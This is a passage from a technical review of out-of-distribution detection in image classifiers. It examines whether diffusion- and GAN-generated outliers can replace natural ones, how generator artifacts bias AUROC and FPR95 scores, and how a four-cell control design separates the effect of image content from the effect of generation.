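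ViM combines features and logits, and GradNorm uses the size of a gradient inside the network. With the ResNet-50, every score except GradNorm rates BigGAN's pictures as closer to the ID data than real photographs are, and Stable Diffusion's pictures as farther away. GradNorm mainly flags BigGAN's pictures as OOD. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the generator, the classifier and the detection score together.

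Averaging over generators can hide their separate effects. The mean MSP result for the ResNet-50 is 55.59%, which looks like almost no effect because it combines two clear effects in opposite directions.

The accuracies may help explain these AUROCs. The ResNet-50 classifies 74.2% of real photographs correctly, so BigGAN's pictures are easier for it and Stable Diffusion's are much harder. Some of the Stable Diffusion pictures may show the wrong thing, because class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey, but a prompt with that word could easily produce the toy. Guille-Escuret and colleagues made this mistake in another of their test sets, where they matched photographs of toy kites to the bird class. A detector that flags a toy kite as unfamiliar is right, so these AUROCs probably overstate the effect of artifacts.

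#### Why generated images can look too familiar

Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023), in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, studied the change from photograph to generated image in small steps. They added noise to CIFAR-10 images up to a chosen step between 0 and 100 and removed it with EDM, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Step 0 leaves the photograph unchanged, and step 100 gives a fully generated image. They then passed the results to a ResNet-18 trained on real images.

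The classifier's predictions had lower entropy at later steps, meaning that it concentrated its probability on fewer classes. Low entropy normally goes with a high maximum probability, so the MSP detection score would also fall. The feature vectors of the generated pictures clustered near the centre of those of the real pictures and covered the outer regions poorly.

Yamaguchi and Fukuda explain this by the way diffusion models generate images. In simplified form, each denoising step changes the image $x$ as follows:

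$$x_{t-1} = x_t + \frac{\delta}{2}\,\nabla_x \log p(x_t) + \sqrt{\delta}\, z$$

The gradient points towards more probable images, so repeated steps of size δ move the image towards a typical member of its class. The random noise $z$ should keep the images spread out, but it didn't fully do so in these experiments.

#### Newer generators

The newest direct test, *GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026), suggests the opposite. The study generated 60,000 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with three recent text-to-image models, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, and shrank them from 512×512 to 32×32 pixels with Lanczos interpolation. All 17 classifiers tested were less accurate on these pictures than on real CIFAR-10 test images. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 93.66% to 84.73%, and that of the best model, Swin-Base, fell from 98.83% to 96.86%.

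A fifth of the prompts asked for difficult pictures, such as ones with a partly hidden object or slight motion blur. These prompts could explain the ResNet-50's whole drop in accuracy only if it scored about 49% on them, which seems too low for slight blur and partial occlusion. Khan and colleagues also found a moderate distance between the generated and real sets and attributed part of it to smoother textures. They report accuracies, not detection scores, so the study is only indirect evidence that the generated pictures would score higher.

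The difference between the studies may come from the generators' training data. EDM was trained on CIFAR-10 and BigGAN on ImageNet, so both learned to reproduce photographs the classifier was also trained on. Stable Diffusion and the three newer models were trained on much broader collections, so their hens and horses may not look like those in the ID data. This is a guess based on a handful of generators, but it fits a result for CLIP, which, like text-to-image models, was trained on captioned web images. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) reports that generated images had higher average CLIP similarity to their class than real images retrieved for the same tasks. Some generated "flutes" had fairly high similarities of 0.263 to 0.285 even though a person can immediately see they are wrong, so a CLIP-based detector might accept them.

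Better image quality has not removed these differences. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained ImageNet classifiers on pictures from 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts were class names, classifiers trained on pictures from newer models were less accurate on real photographs. The pictures covered a narrower range than photographs, which should make them look more typical. Their fine textures also differed from those of photographs, which could make them look less familiar. Generated training data harmed the performance of a classifier limited to 9×9-pixel patches far more than that of one that saw only depth maps, so the overall shapes were mostly right. It is hard to predict whether the narrower range or the different textures will affect a given detector more, and easier to measure this with a control.

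### Detectors trained on generated outliers

Training can turn a harmless trace into the main cue. Suppose that every generated picture carries a trace and no photograph does, and let $a(x)$ be 1 if the trace is present and 0 otherwise. Let $q(x)$ be the predictions of an ordinary classifier with $K$ classes that has never trained on outliers. A network can then satisfy outlier exposure with the rule

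$$p_c(x) = \begin{cases} q_c(x) & \text{if } a(x) = 0 \\ 1/K & \text{if } a(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

The loss on ID photographs is the same as for the ordinary classifier. The loss on generated outliers is $\log K$, the lowest possible value, so the outlier term does not require the network to learn anything about content. Natural outliers carry no trace, so training leaves their MSP scores unchanged.

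The loss in *BOOD* (2025), one of the diffusion methods described earlier, is even closer to a test for generated images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log \sigma(\phi(E(x)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\big[-\log\big(1-\sigma(\phi(E(x')))\big)\big]$$

Here $E$ is the energy, φ is a small network and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. All the ID images are photographs and all the outliers are generated, so this is the usual loss for a real-versus-generated classifier whose output depends on the image only through its energy. If φ gives 5 for every photograph and −5 for every generated image, the loss is 0.013. A network that can't separate the two has a loss of 1.386.

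These formulas show what a network could learn, and there is some reason to think it would. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) says that deep networks generally tend to rely more on easily learned local cues than on more complex relationships in the scene. A generator's trace can be such a cue even in very small pictures. Khan and colleagues found that fine-tuned classifiers separated CIFAR-10 photographs from the 32×32 generated pictures with 97% to 99.9% accuracy, so shrinking had not removed the differences.

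The noise experiment of Hendrycks and colleagues fits the rule above, since their classifier memorised the noise and got no better at detecting new outliers. Generated outliers are a less extreme case. Adding noise to an image doesn't change the object in it, so if the distorted images showed known classes, the noise was the only cue available. A generated airliner differs from a photographed barn in content as well as artifacts, and a network may learn both differences. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the GAN of Lee and colleagues worked better than noise, which suggests that generated outliers need not fail, though they still preferred diverse natural images.

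### The four-cell comparison

To separate the effect of content from that of generation, a developer needs detection scores for four groups of images. The mean scores below are invented, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1.

| | Known classes (ID) | New classes (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0 | 1 |
| Generated pictures | 1 | 2 |

New content raises the mean score by 1, and so does generation. For two normal distributions with a variance of 1 and means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the AUROC is

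$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_2 - m_1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The four cells then give these results:

| Comparison | What differs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Natural OOD against real ID | Content | 76.0% |
| Generated ID against real ID | Generation | 76.0% |
| Generated OOD against generated ID | Content | 76.0% |
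| Generated OOD against real ID | Content and generation | 92.1% |

Most tests of generated outliers report only how well the detector separates them from real ID images. In this example, that comparison gives an AUROC of 92.1%, although the detector reaches only 76.0% on natural outliers. FPR95 is just as misleading. At the threshold that accepts 95% of real ID images (1.645), the detector accepts 74.1% of natural outliers but only 36.1% of generated ones. It also flags 25.9% of generated ID images, compared with 5% of real ones.

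Now suppose that generation makes images look more typical, so that the generated outliers have a mean score of 0.5. Their AUROC against real ID images is 63.8%, and the detector accepts 87.4% of them at the same threshold. A developer might reject a usable detector because of these results. If the control has shifted by the same amount, to −0.5, its AUROC against real ID images is 36.2%, which shows that generation has shifted the scores. The AUROC of the generated outliers against the control is still 76.0%.

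Shifts of this size are realistic. If the BROAD scores were normally distributed with equal variances, the ResNet-50's MSP results would correspond to a shift of +0.73 standard deviations for Stable Diffusion and −0.31 for BigGAN. Outliers with a true AUROC of 76% would then have a measured AUROC of about 89% if Stable Diffusion generated the images and 69% if BigGAN did.

The effects of content and generation add up in the detection scores but not in AUROC. In the example, each raises AUROC 26 points above chance on its own, but together they raise it 42 points, not 52. Subtracting the control's excess over chance from the AUROC of the generated outliers would therefore give the wrong answer. Comparing generated OOD data with generated ID data avoids the subtraction.

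#### Reading the cells after training

The four cells can show whether a detector trained on generated outliers has learned the trace. Suppose training moves both generated means to 4 and leaves real ID images at 0 and natural outliers at 1. The AUROC of generated outliers against real ID images rises to 99.8%, while that of natural outliers stays at 76.0%. Generated outliers against the control give 50%, because the detector gives generated images the same high average score whatever they depict.

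Training on outliers can make a classifier less certain about altered images in general, so higher scores on the control do not by themselves prove that the detector is responding to the generator's trace. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared two ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with outlier exposure to natural images. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes with a changed appearance. A generated control also consists of known classes with a changed appearance. Scoring the same four cells with a detector trained on natural outliers helps separate the two explanations. If the control's scores rise much more after training on generated outliers than after training on natural ones, the generator's trace is the likely reason.

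### What the comparison assumes

The design assumes that the real and generated pictures in each column have the same content. In the OOD column, the generated pictures should show the same classes as the real ones, in similar proportions. If photographed apples were compared with generated airliners, the difference in scores would reflect both the effect of generation and how unfamiliar each class is.

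Matching class names is not enough, as the kites show. *Forte* (2024) uses two methods that stay closer to the original photographs. The first captions each photograph with a model and generates a new picture from the caption. The second starts Stable Diffusion from the photograph and varies the strength of the change from 0.3 to 1.0. The distance between the real and generated sets grew with the strength. A weak change preserves the content best but may leave weaker artifacts than a full generation, so the control should use the same strength as the outliers.

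The control must also go through every stage that the outliers do. For Dream-OOD, this means decoding ordinary image embeddings of a known class instead of sampled outlier embeddings. For SONA, one could edit an image of one barn into an image of another, because an image generated from the text prompt "barn" would lack any artifacts that editing adds.

For CIFAR-10, the existing data set of Khan and colleagues can serve as a control, and a developer could produce outliers by replacing the class names in their prompt template. The template has separate slots for subtype, scene, camera angle, lighting and action, so it is easy to keep the setting the same for known and new classes. If the outliers come from a different generator, the developer would have to regenerate the control with that generator.

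The design also assumes that generation has the same effect on known and new classes. One can test this with the interaction term

$$I = \big(m_{\text{gen, OOD}} - m_{\text{real, OOD}}\big) - \big(m_{\text{gen, ID}} - m_{\text{real, ID}}\big)$$

where each $m$ is the mean score of a cell. In the first example, $I$ = (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0. If the generated outliers had a mean of 3 instead, $I$ would be 1, and generated OOD against generated ID would give 92.1%, so the control would no longer correct the error. In the example of the detector that learned the trace, $I$ = (4 − 1) − (4 − 0) = −1.

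With $n$ independent images in each cell and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of $I$ is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For σ = 1, the margin of error is about 0.39 with 100 images per cell and about 0.12 with 1,000, so a sizeable interaction could go undetected with only 100. Images from the same prompt are not fully independent, so the real margins are somewhat larger.

The value of $I$ also depends on the scale of the score. Replacing every score $s$ by $e^s$ leaves all the AUROCs unchanged, but in the first example it raises $I$ from 0 to 4.87. The opposite can happen with MSP because it has an upper limit, so an outlier whose prediction is already almost uniform can't score much higher, however strong the artifact. Comparing two AUROCs as well therefore helps: generated OOD against generated ID, and natural OOD against real ID. They don't depend on the scale, and a clear gap between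 them means the generated pair can't replace the natural one for this detector.

A gap alone isn't enough to identify which assumption failed. The generator may leave stronger artifacts in images of unusual objects, or its apples may just be more typical than the photographed ones. Looking at the images is probably the quickest way to find out.

### Generated ID images as a remedy

The control can also become part of the training data. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2023), in *SIO*, train a classifier on photographs and generated pictures of the known classes together:

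$$\min_f\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{real ID}}\big[L(x,y;f)\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\sim\text{generated ID}}\big[L(\tilde x,\tilde y;f)\big]$$

The loss $L$ can come from almost any existing method. For CIFAR-10, they generated a million images with StyleGAN2 and set α to 0.8, so 20% of the ID images in each training batch were generated. They kept the number of training steps the same. The near-OOD test set was CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD sets were also natural, or at least not generated.

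| Method, CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD AUROC | With SIO | Far-OOD AUROC | With SIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.71% | 89.86% | 91.37% | 93.59% |
| Energy | 86.24% | 90.03% | 92.26% | 95.17% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.38% | 91.15% | 93.51% | 94.56% |
| Outlier exposure | 88.62% | 90.16% | 97.16% | 96.92% |
| Average of 18 methods | 86.25% | 89.04% | 92.05% | 94.11% |

Of the 36 CIFAR-10 results, only far-OOD detection with outlier exposure got worse. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that this task depends mainly on low-level image statistics, which the generated pictures may have blurred. On CIFAR-100, the average near-OOD score rose much less, from 76.63% to 77.20%, and the score for MSP fell by half a point.

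They think SIO works because more varied ID images make a network rely less on shortcuts. Detection generally improved with the number of generated pictures, and it improved even in settings where classification accuracy did not, which supports this explanation. Picture quality also mattered. MSP averaged 91.73% over near- and far-OOD data with StyleGAN pictures, 89.29% with pictures from the least realistic GAN, and 89.04% with no generated pictures. The mixing ratio mattered too, since simply pooling the million generated pictures with the 50,000 photographs, which makes α about 0.05, lowered performance.

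The outlier exposure in these experiments used natural outliers. With generated outliers, SIO should share ATOL's advantage of having the trace in both the ID and the outlier training data. A network that gives a uniform prediction for every picture with the trace would also do so for the generated ID pictures. With ten classes and α = 0.8, this shortcut would raise the ID loss by up to 0.2 × log 10 ≈ 0.46, whereas it would not raise it if only the outliers had the trace.

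But this remedy is incomplete. In a training batch with 80 ID photographs, 20 generated ID pictures and 100 generated outliers, the network has to use content to sort the 120 generated pictures, but every picture without a trace is still ID. It can therefore learn that the absence of a trace means "known class", and would then mistake natural outliers for known classes, since they have no trace either. What it learns about content from the generated pictures may carry over to photographs, but the loss doesn't require it. Adding a few natural outliers to the batch would fix this. If none are available for training, the detector should at least be tested on natural outliers.

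### What the scores measure without artifacts

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure the wrong thing, a more basic problem that even a perfect generator would not fix. MSP and energy measure whether the classifier is uncertain about which known label to assign, and distances in feature space measure whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and training only encourages a classifier to learn features that help separate its own classes.

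In one example, a ResNet-18 learned to classify only airplanes, cats and trucks. Its training didn't require it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than chance. Uncertainty scores can make the opposite error and mistake ambiguous images of known classes for outliers. ImageNet photographs that show several known classes had unusually high uncertainty, and the AUROC between them and real outliers was only about 60%.

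Training on outliers does not fully solve this either. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra OOD class made of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Generated outliers would have the same limit, even without artifacts, if they covered only some of the ways natural outliers can differ.

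Their conclusion that the approach is "fundamentally flawed" seems too strong. They estimate the unavoidable error by training a linear classifier on ID and OOD features, but a non-linear one might separate them better. Fine-tuning with outliers can also change the features themselves, and outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes in their own tests. The narrower claim, that a score can change for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar content, is well supported.

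The number of objects in a picture also affects the generated ID control. Guille-Escuret and colleagues compared photographs containing at least two known ImageNet classes with similar photographs containing only one. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of MSP against ID images was 67.52% for the first group and 53.32% for the second, so extra objects alone can raise the score. Generated pictures are often biased toward fewer objects. Khan and colleagues, for example, request a single main subject in every prompt, and an ImageNet control made this way could score lower than real photographs even if its pixels contained no artifacts. The control would be fairer if the prompts were captions listing everything in a real ID photograph, like the second set Adamkiewicz and colleagues used.

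## Training on generated outliers and testing on natural ones

Testing whether generated outliers can replace natural ones in training requires training a classifier on each kind and testing both on natural outliers from new classes. Published comparisons have produced different results. Natural outliers worked much better in 2018, the result depended on the metric in 2023, and a 2024 method outperformed natural outliers in its own paper's tests. Better generators probably explain part of this change, but the studies also differ in their losses, detection scores, test sets and numbers of images.

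### A GAN and natural photographs in 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues compared three versions of a wide residual network, a type of image classifier. They trained the first only on ID data and the second together with the GAN of Lee and colleagues, which generates images near the edge of the ID data. They made the third by training the second further on natural outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. All three used the MSP score.

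| ID data | Metric | No outliers | GAN outliers | GAN, then natural outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 (2018 convention) | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 (2018 convention) | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

In this convention, FPR95 measures false alarms on ID images. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised AUROC by 1.5 points but also raised FPR95 by 5 points. The natural photographs then raised AUROC by 7.6 points and cut false alarms by more than two thirds.

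The network in the last column had already trained with the GAN, so its result doesn't show what natural outliers achieve alone. It also had extra training, and no control received the same extra training without natural outliers. In the paper's main experiment, natural outliers raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 73.1% to 87.9% with a narrower network and no GAN. There is therefore no sign that the GAN stage was needed, although the two experiments used different training code.

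The GAN was also at a disadvantage because Hendrycks and colleagues kept the default settings and used one network for all test sets, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained and tuned a new network for each test set, using images from that set. Using one network is closer to real use, where nobody has samples of the outliers in advance, but it may understate what a well-tuned GAN can do. Hendrycks and colleagues left out Tiny ImageNet as ID data because this type of GAN could not generate such images stably.

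Three of the eight test sets in the CIFAR experiments consist of random noise or computer-drawn blobs, and they inflate some of the averages. In the main experiment with CIFAR-100 as the training data, the gain from natural outliers was 14.8 points over all eight sets but 10.4 points over the five sets of photographs. When CIFAR-10 images were the outliers to detect, the gain was only 0.3 points. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the gain over the five sets of photographs was 7.6 points, from 89.0% to 96.6%, so the noise and blobs don't explain the main result there.

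Many of the experiments used only about 1% of the 80 million natural images, and reducing the outliers to 50,000 hardly affected detection. The size of the natural collection therefore doesn't explain its advantage either, and a generated set of moderate size should be able to work about as well if its images are varied enough.

Later tests of the same GAN method gave even worse results. Du and colleagues found that with CIFAR-100 as ID data, the method had an AUROC of 69.21%, compared with 76.45% for MSP without outliers. Classification accuracy fell from 79.04% to 70.12%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the GAN reduced AUROC from 90.01% to 66.98%. A GAN is unlikely to generate outliers near the boundary of the known classes if it can't produce convincing images of those classes.

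### Dream-OOD and 300,000 natural images

Dream-OOD replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion, which eliminated unstable training. Du and colleagues generated 1,000 outliers for each CIFAR-100 class, or 100,000 in total, and trained a ResNet-34 on them. In an appendix, they compared this network with one trained on 300,000 natural images that contain no CIFAR-100 classes.

| Training outliers, CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | AUROC |
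|---|---|---|
| None, energy score | 80.19% | 77.07% |
| 300,000 natural images | 54.32% | 91.34% |
| 100,000 Dream-OOD images | 40.31% | 90.15% |

Du and colleagues conclude that Dream-OOD can match or outperform natural outliers. Its FPR95 is 14 points better, but its AUROC is 1.2 points worse.

#### How the two metrics can disagree

Let $F$ be FPR95. The detector rejects a share $1-F$ of the outliers, and each of these has a higher score than at least 95% of the ID images. If $h$ is the average share of ID images that a rejected outlier outranks, and $a$ is the same average for an accepted outlier, then

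$$\text{AUROC} = (1-F)\,h + F\,a, \qquad 0.95 \le h \le 1$$

This gives a range for $a$ from the published numbers. For Dream-OOD, $F$ is 0.4031 and AUROC is 0.9015, so the accepted outliers outrank between 76% and 83% of ID images on average. For the network trained on natural outliers, the range is 84% to 88%. That network accepts more outliers than Dream-OOD at the 95% threshold, but it ranks them higher relative to the ID images, so more of them lie just below the threshold.

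The better choice therefore depends on how many false alarms a developer can tolerate. At a 5% false alarm rate, the network trained on Dream-OOD's generated outliers catches more outliers. The network trained on natural outliers has a higher AUROC, so it must catch more at some other false alarm rates.

#### Uneven results across test sets

Dream-OOD's average hides large differences between the five test sets:

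| Test set | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 58.75% | 87.01% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 70.85% | 79.94% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 24.25% | 95.23% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 1.10% | 99.73% |
| Textures | 46.60% | 88.82% |

iSUN and Places365 both contain photographs of scenes, but the detector accepts almost none of the iSUN images and 71% of those from Places365. Content alone is unlikely to explain such a gap. One possibility is that the iSUN images and the generated outliers carry similar traces of resizing, which the smoothness score or a second resizing method could test. Without iSUN, the average FPR95 rises from 40.31% to 50.11%. Du and colleagues give only averages for the natural outliers, so it isn't possible to compare the two networks without iSUN.

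None of the five sets is a near-OOD set such as Tiny ImageNet or CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't cover the outliers that are hardest to detect.

Du and colleagues write that both networks used the same training configuration, but they don't specify whether the network trained on natural outliers also used Dream-OOD's energy-based loss. If it did, the weight of that loss may still have suited the generated images better, since Du and colleagues used different weights for different datasets (2.5 for CIFAR-100 and 1.0 for ImageNet-100). They report the spread over three runs for Dream-OOD (0.8 points in FPR95 and 0.3 in AUROC) but not for the natural outliers.

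On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD reached an FPR95 of 38.76% and an AUROC of 92.02%. ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values in an ordinary classifier and needs no outliers, reached 41.17% and 91.64%. This advantage is small given that Dream-OOD takes about 10 hours to generate its images and another 8 to learn its embedding space.

Where the outliers lie matters more than which model generates them. Du and colleagues tested the most obvious kind of generated outlier, realistic pictures of new classes, by prompting the same diffusion model with the names of the 900 remaining ImageNet classes. With the same number of images as Dream-OOD, AUROC on ImageNet-100 fell to 87.84%, slightly below the 89.46% that the energy score reached without any outliers.

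### SONA on ImageNet-200

SONA also uses the names of new classes, but it edits ID photographs instead of generating whole images from a prompt. Yoon and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset used in OpenOOD. The natural outliers were photographs of the other 800 classes in ImageNet-1k, and SONA took its new class names from the same 800. Neither near-OOD set, SSB-hard or NINCO, contains any ImageNet-1k class, so the training and test outliers do not overlap. The far-OOD sets were iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

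| Training outliers | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, MSP | 83.34% | 90.13% | 86.37% |
| None, energy | 82.50% | 90.86% | 86.37% |
| Natural, outlier exposure | 84.84% | 89.02% | 85.82% |
| Dream-OOD | 80.62% | 92.29% | 85.79% |
| SONA | 88.38% | 95.87% | 86.64% |

Dream-OOD improved far-OOD detection but made near-OOD detection worse than it was without outliers. Natural outliers improved near-OOD detection but made far-OOD detection worse, at least compared with MSP. SONA improved both. It beat natural outliers by 2.4 points on NINCO, whose makers checked every image by hand, and by 4.7 points on SSB-hard. Both leads are far larger than SONA's variation between five random seeds, which was about 0.2 points.

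These results are the strongest evidence that generated outliers can do better than natural ones. However, the natural baseline may be weak. Its numbers are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for OpenOOD, so Yoon and colleagues probably copied them instead of training that network alongside their own. The two methods may also use different detection scores, since SONA uses energy and outlier exposure was designed with MSP.

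Performance also depends heavily on how a method uses natural outliers. In the same table, four methods that train on the 800 natural classes have near-OOD AUROCs ranging from 74.30% to 84.84%, a range about three times as wide as SONA's lead over the best of them. One of the four, MixOE, blends natural outliers with ID images to bring them closer to the ID data, but it reached only 82.62%, so placing outliers near the ID data evidently isn't enough on its own.

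#### Backgrounds and the extra loss

One term in SONA's training loss minimises the mutual information between the features of each generated outlier and those of the photograph it came from, so that knowing one should reveal as little as possible about the other. This term can't apply in the same way to natural outliers because they have no source photograph.

Yoon and colleagues removed parts of the loss and parts of the guidance separately. Unless otherwise stated, each row in the table adds something to the row above it in the same group.

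| Variant | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss, with full SONA images** | | |
| Classification only, no outliers | 82.50% | 90.86% |
| Add outlier exposure | 87.19% | 94.52% |
| Add the mutual-information term | 88.38% | 95.87% |
| **Guidance** | | |
| Ordinary guidance over the whole picture (separate baseline) | 82.85% | 91.19% |
| Remove the known object | 83.74% | 93.42% |
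| Add a new object, but not over the background | 84.56% | 94.21% |
| Preserve the ID background | 88.38% | 95.87% |

The extra loss accounts for 1.2 points on near-OOD data and 1.4 on far-OOD data. Without it, SONA still beats natural outliers by 2.4 and 5.5 points.

Preserving the background adds 3.8 points of AUROC on near-OOD data, more than any other change to the guidance, and 1.7 points on far-OOD data. Without this step, near-OOD AUROC is 84.56%, slightly below the 84.84% reached with natural outliers. Allowing the new object to extend over the background lowers near-OOD AUROC by a further 2 points. SONA's advantage on near-OOD data therefore seems to depend mainly on keeping the original background, which stops the network from using the background to recognise an outlier.

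Yoon and colleagues didn't test the background step without the extra loss, so the gains from the two can't simply be added. The size of the background mask is also unclear. The main text refers to the 1–5% of positions least affected by the class name, but the appendix sets the threshold to 0.2, which could mean 20%.

The new class names mattered less than the editing. Prompts from LAION, the web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, gave 87.33% on near-OOD data and 94.65% on far-OOD data. A developer without a list of 800 related classes would therefore score about one percentage point lower.

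#### SONA on other data sets

On ImageNet-1k, SONA reached a near-OOD AUROC of 85.32%, compared with 82.65% for outlier exposure and 76.02% for MSP. The far-OOD results were 94.82%, 89.74% and 85.23%. The methods ranked in the same order as on ImageNet-200, except that natural outliers also improved far-OOD detection here.

The CIFAR-100 results are less clear. Yoon and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the near-OOD set and took the new class names from CIFAR-10. On that near-OOD set, SONA reached 84.07%, compared with 82.07% for MSP and 83.34% for the nearest-neighbour distance, neither of which needs outliers. SONA's gains over MSP were much larger on the far-OOD sets, at 21 points on house numbers and 17 on scenes, which is surprising for a method designed to improve near-OOD detection.

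Their figure for natural outliers on Tiny ImageNet, 79.62%, is also hard to reconcile with OpenOOD, where Zhang and colleagues reported an average of 88.30% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. If both figures described the same network, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 would have to be about 97%, but Hendrycks and colleagues got only 75.7% on CIFAR-10 with the same in-distribution data, and outlier exposure barely helped. The two studies must have used different natural outliers or different training, so 79.62% is a poor estimate of what natural outliers can achieve.

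Another test on ImageNet-200 added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the ID data. Near-OOD AUROC was then 54.35% for MSP, 56.58% for natural outliers, 51.27% for Dream-OOD and 58.22% for SONA. SONA still scored highest, but its result is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so training on its outliers doesn't make a detector ignore changes in appearance.

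### Outliers made from the training images alone

Both diffusion methods depend on a generator trained on billions of web images, whereas VOS and NPOS sample outliers from the features of the ID images. On ImageNet-200, VOS had almost no effect. Its near- and far-OOD AUROCs were 82.51% and 91.00%, compared with 82.50% and 90.86% for the energy score without outliers. NPOS reached only 79.40% on near-OOD data but 94.49% on far-OOD data. Nearest-neighbour distance without outliers reached 81.57% and 93.16%, so the outliers may contribute little to NPOS's high far-OOD result.

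VOS did better on ImageNet-1k, where it raised near-OOD AUROC from 75.89% to 78.26%. Training on natural outliers gave a higher AUROC of 82.65% in the same table.

ATOL can also work without outside images. Zheng and colleagues trained its GAN on CIFAR images, fine-tuned a wide residual network for ten epochs, and tested it on textures, house numbers and four sets of scenes. The table compares ATOL with two other GAN methods under the same conditions.

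| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 55.60% | 86.46% | 76.72% | 75.79% |
| ManifoldGAN | 26.68% | 94.09% | 73.54% | 77.40% |
| ATOL | 14.66% | 97.05% | 55.22% | 87.24% |

ATOL's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is close to the 97.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured after training the same type of network on natural outliers. However, the test sets differ, and Zheng and colleagues used none of the usual near-OOD sets in this comparison. ATOL may not need natural outliers for training, but they chose its settings by its detection performance on validation outliers rather than from ID data alone.

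The quality of the generator mattered less than one might expect. With BigGAN, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 97.90% and FPR95 fell to 8.61%. With an untrained generator with random weights, the AUROC was still 95.57%. Outliers therefore don't have to look like photographs of new classes to improve detection on these test sets, and a good result on textures and scenes isn't evidence that a generated training set resembles natural near-OOD data.

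### The harm from known classes among the outliers

Generated outliers that show known classes by mistake make detection worse, as Zheng and colleagues found when they increased the share of such images.

The earlier calculation for a horse among the outliers can be extended to any amount of contamination. Suppose that a share $c$ of the outliers looks exactly like ID data and that the rest never does. With $K$ classes and an outlier weight of λ, the prediction that minimises the outlier exposure loss gives the correct class of an ordinary ID image a probability of

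$$p = \frac{1+\lambda c/K}{1+\lambda c}$$

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, this is 95.7% when 10% of the outliers show known classes, 91.8% at 20%, and 82.0% at 50%.

The effect was severe in an ablation of ATOL, in which Zheng and colleagues let the latent regions for its auxiliary ID images and auxiliary outliers overlap, so that similar images could appear in both groups. AUROC fell from 97.01% to 59.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.26% to 51.34% on CIFAR-100. This is an extreme case, because the network had to learn both a class label and a uniform prediction for the same kind of generated image.

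Contamination doesn't always have such a strong effect. Du and colleagues generated pictures from mixtures of two class embeddings and observed that most still showed known classes. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, training on these pictures gave an AUROC of 87.09%, less than Dream-OOD's 90.15% but 10 points more than the energy score without outlier training. If most of the pictures did show known classes, the network can't have learned much about new content from them. Dream-OOD's loss may improve far-OOD detection in some other way, for example by making the network more sensitive to unusual textures.

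Scoring generated pictures of ID classes with the network trained on Dream-OOD outliers could help to test whether it rejects generated pictures regardless of what they depict. Du and colleagues already have suitable pictures, because they adapted Dream-OOD to generate images of known classes. They used these images to improve classification, raising accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.28% to 88.46%.

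### Conditions for a fair comparison

The three direct comparisons with natural outliers differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | GAN, CIFAR | Dream-OOD, CIFAR-100 | SONA, ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated outliers | New images throughout training | 100,000 | About 240,000 |
| Natural outliers | Probably about 800,000 | 300,000 | Up to about 960,000 |
| Natural outliers used alone | No, after GAN training | Yes | Yes |
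| Same loss | Yes, apart from a constant | Not specified | No, SONA has an extra term |
| Near-OOD test set | Yes, but only in the average | No | Yes |
| Outside data behind the generator | None, apart from tuning | 5 billion captioned images | Training images of Stable Diffusion 2, and 800 class names |

The figures for ImageNet-200 are estimates based on the 1.2 million training images in ImageNet-1k.

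A fair comparison needs at least three networks: one trained without outliers, one with natural outliers and one with generated outliers. All three should start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps, because extra training alone can affect detection performance. If the developer already has some natural outliers, a fourth network trained on a mixture of both kinds is useful for testing whether adding generated images improves detection further.

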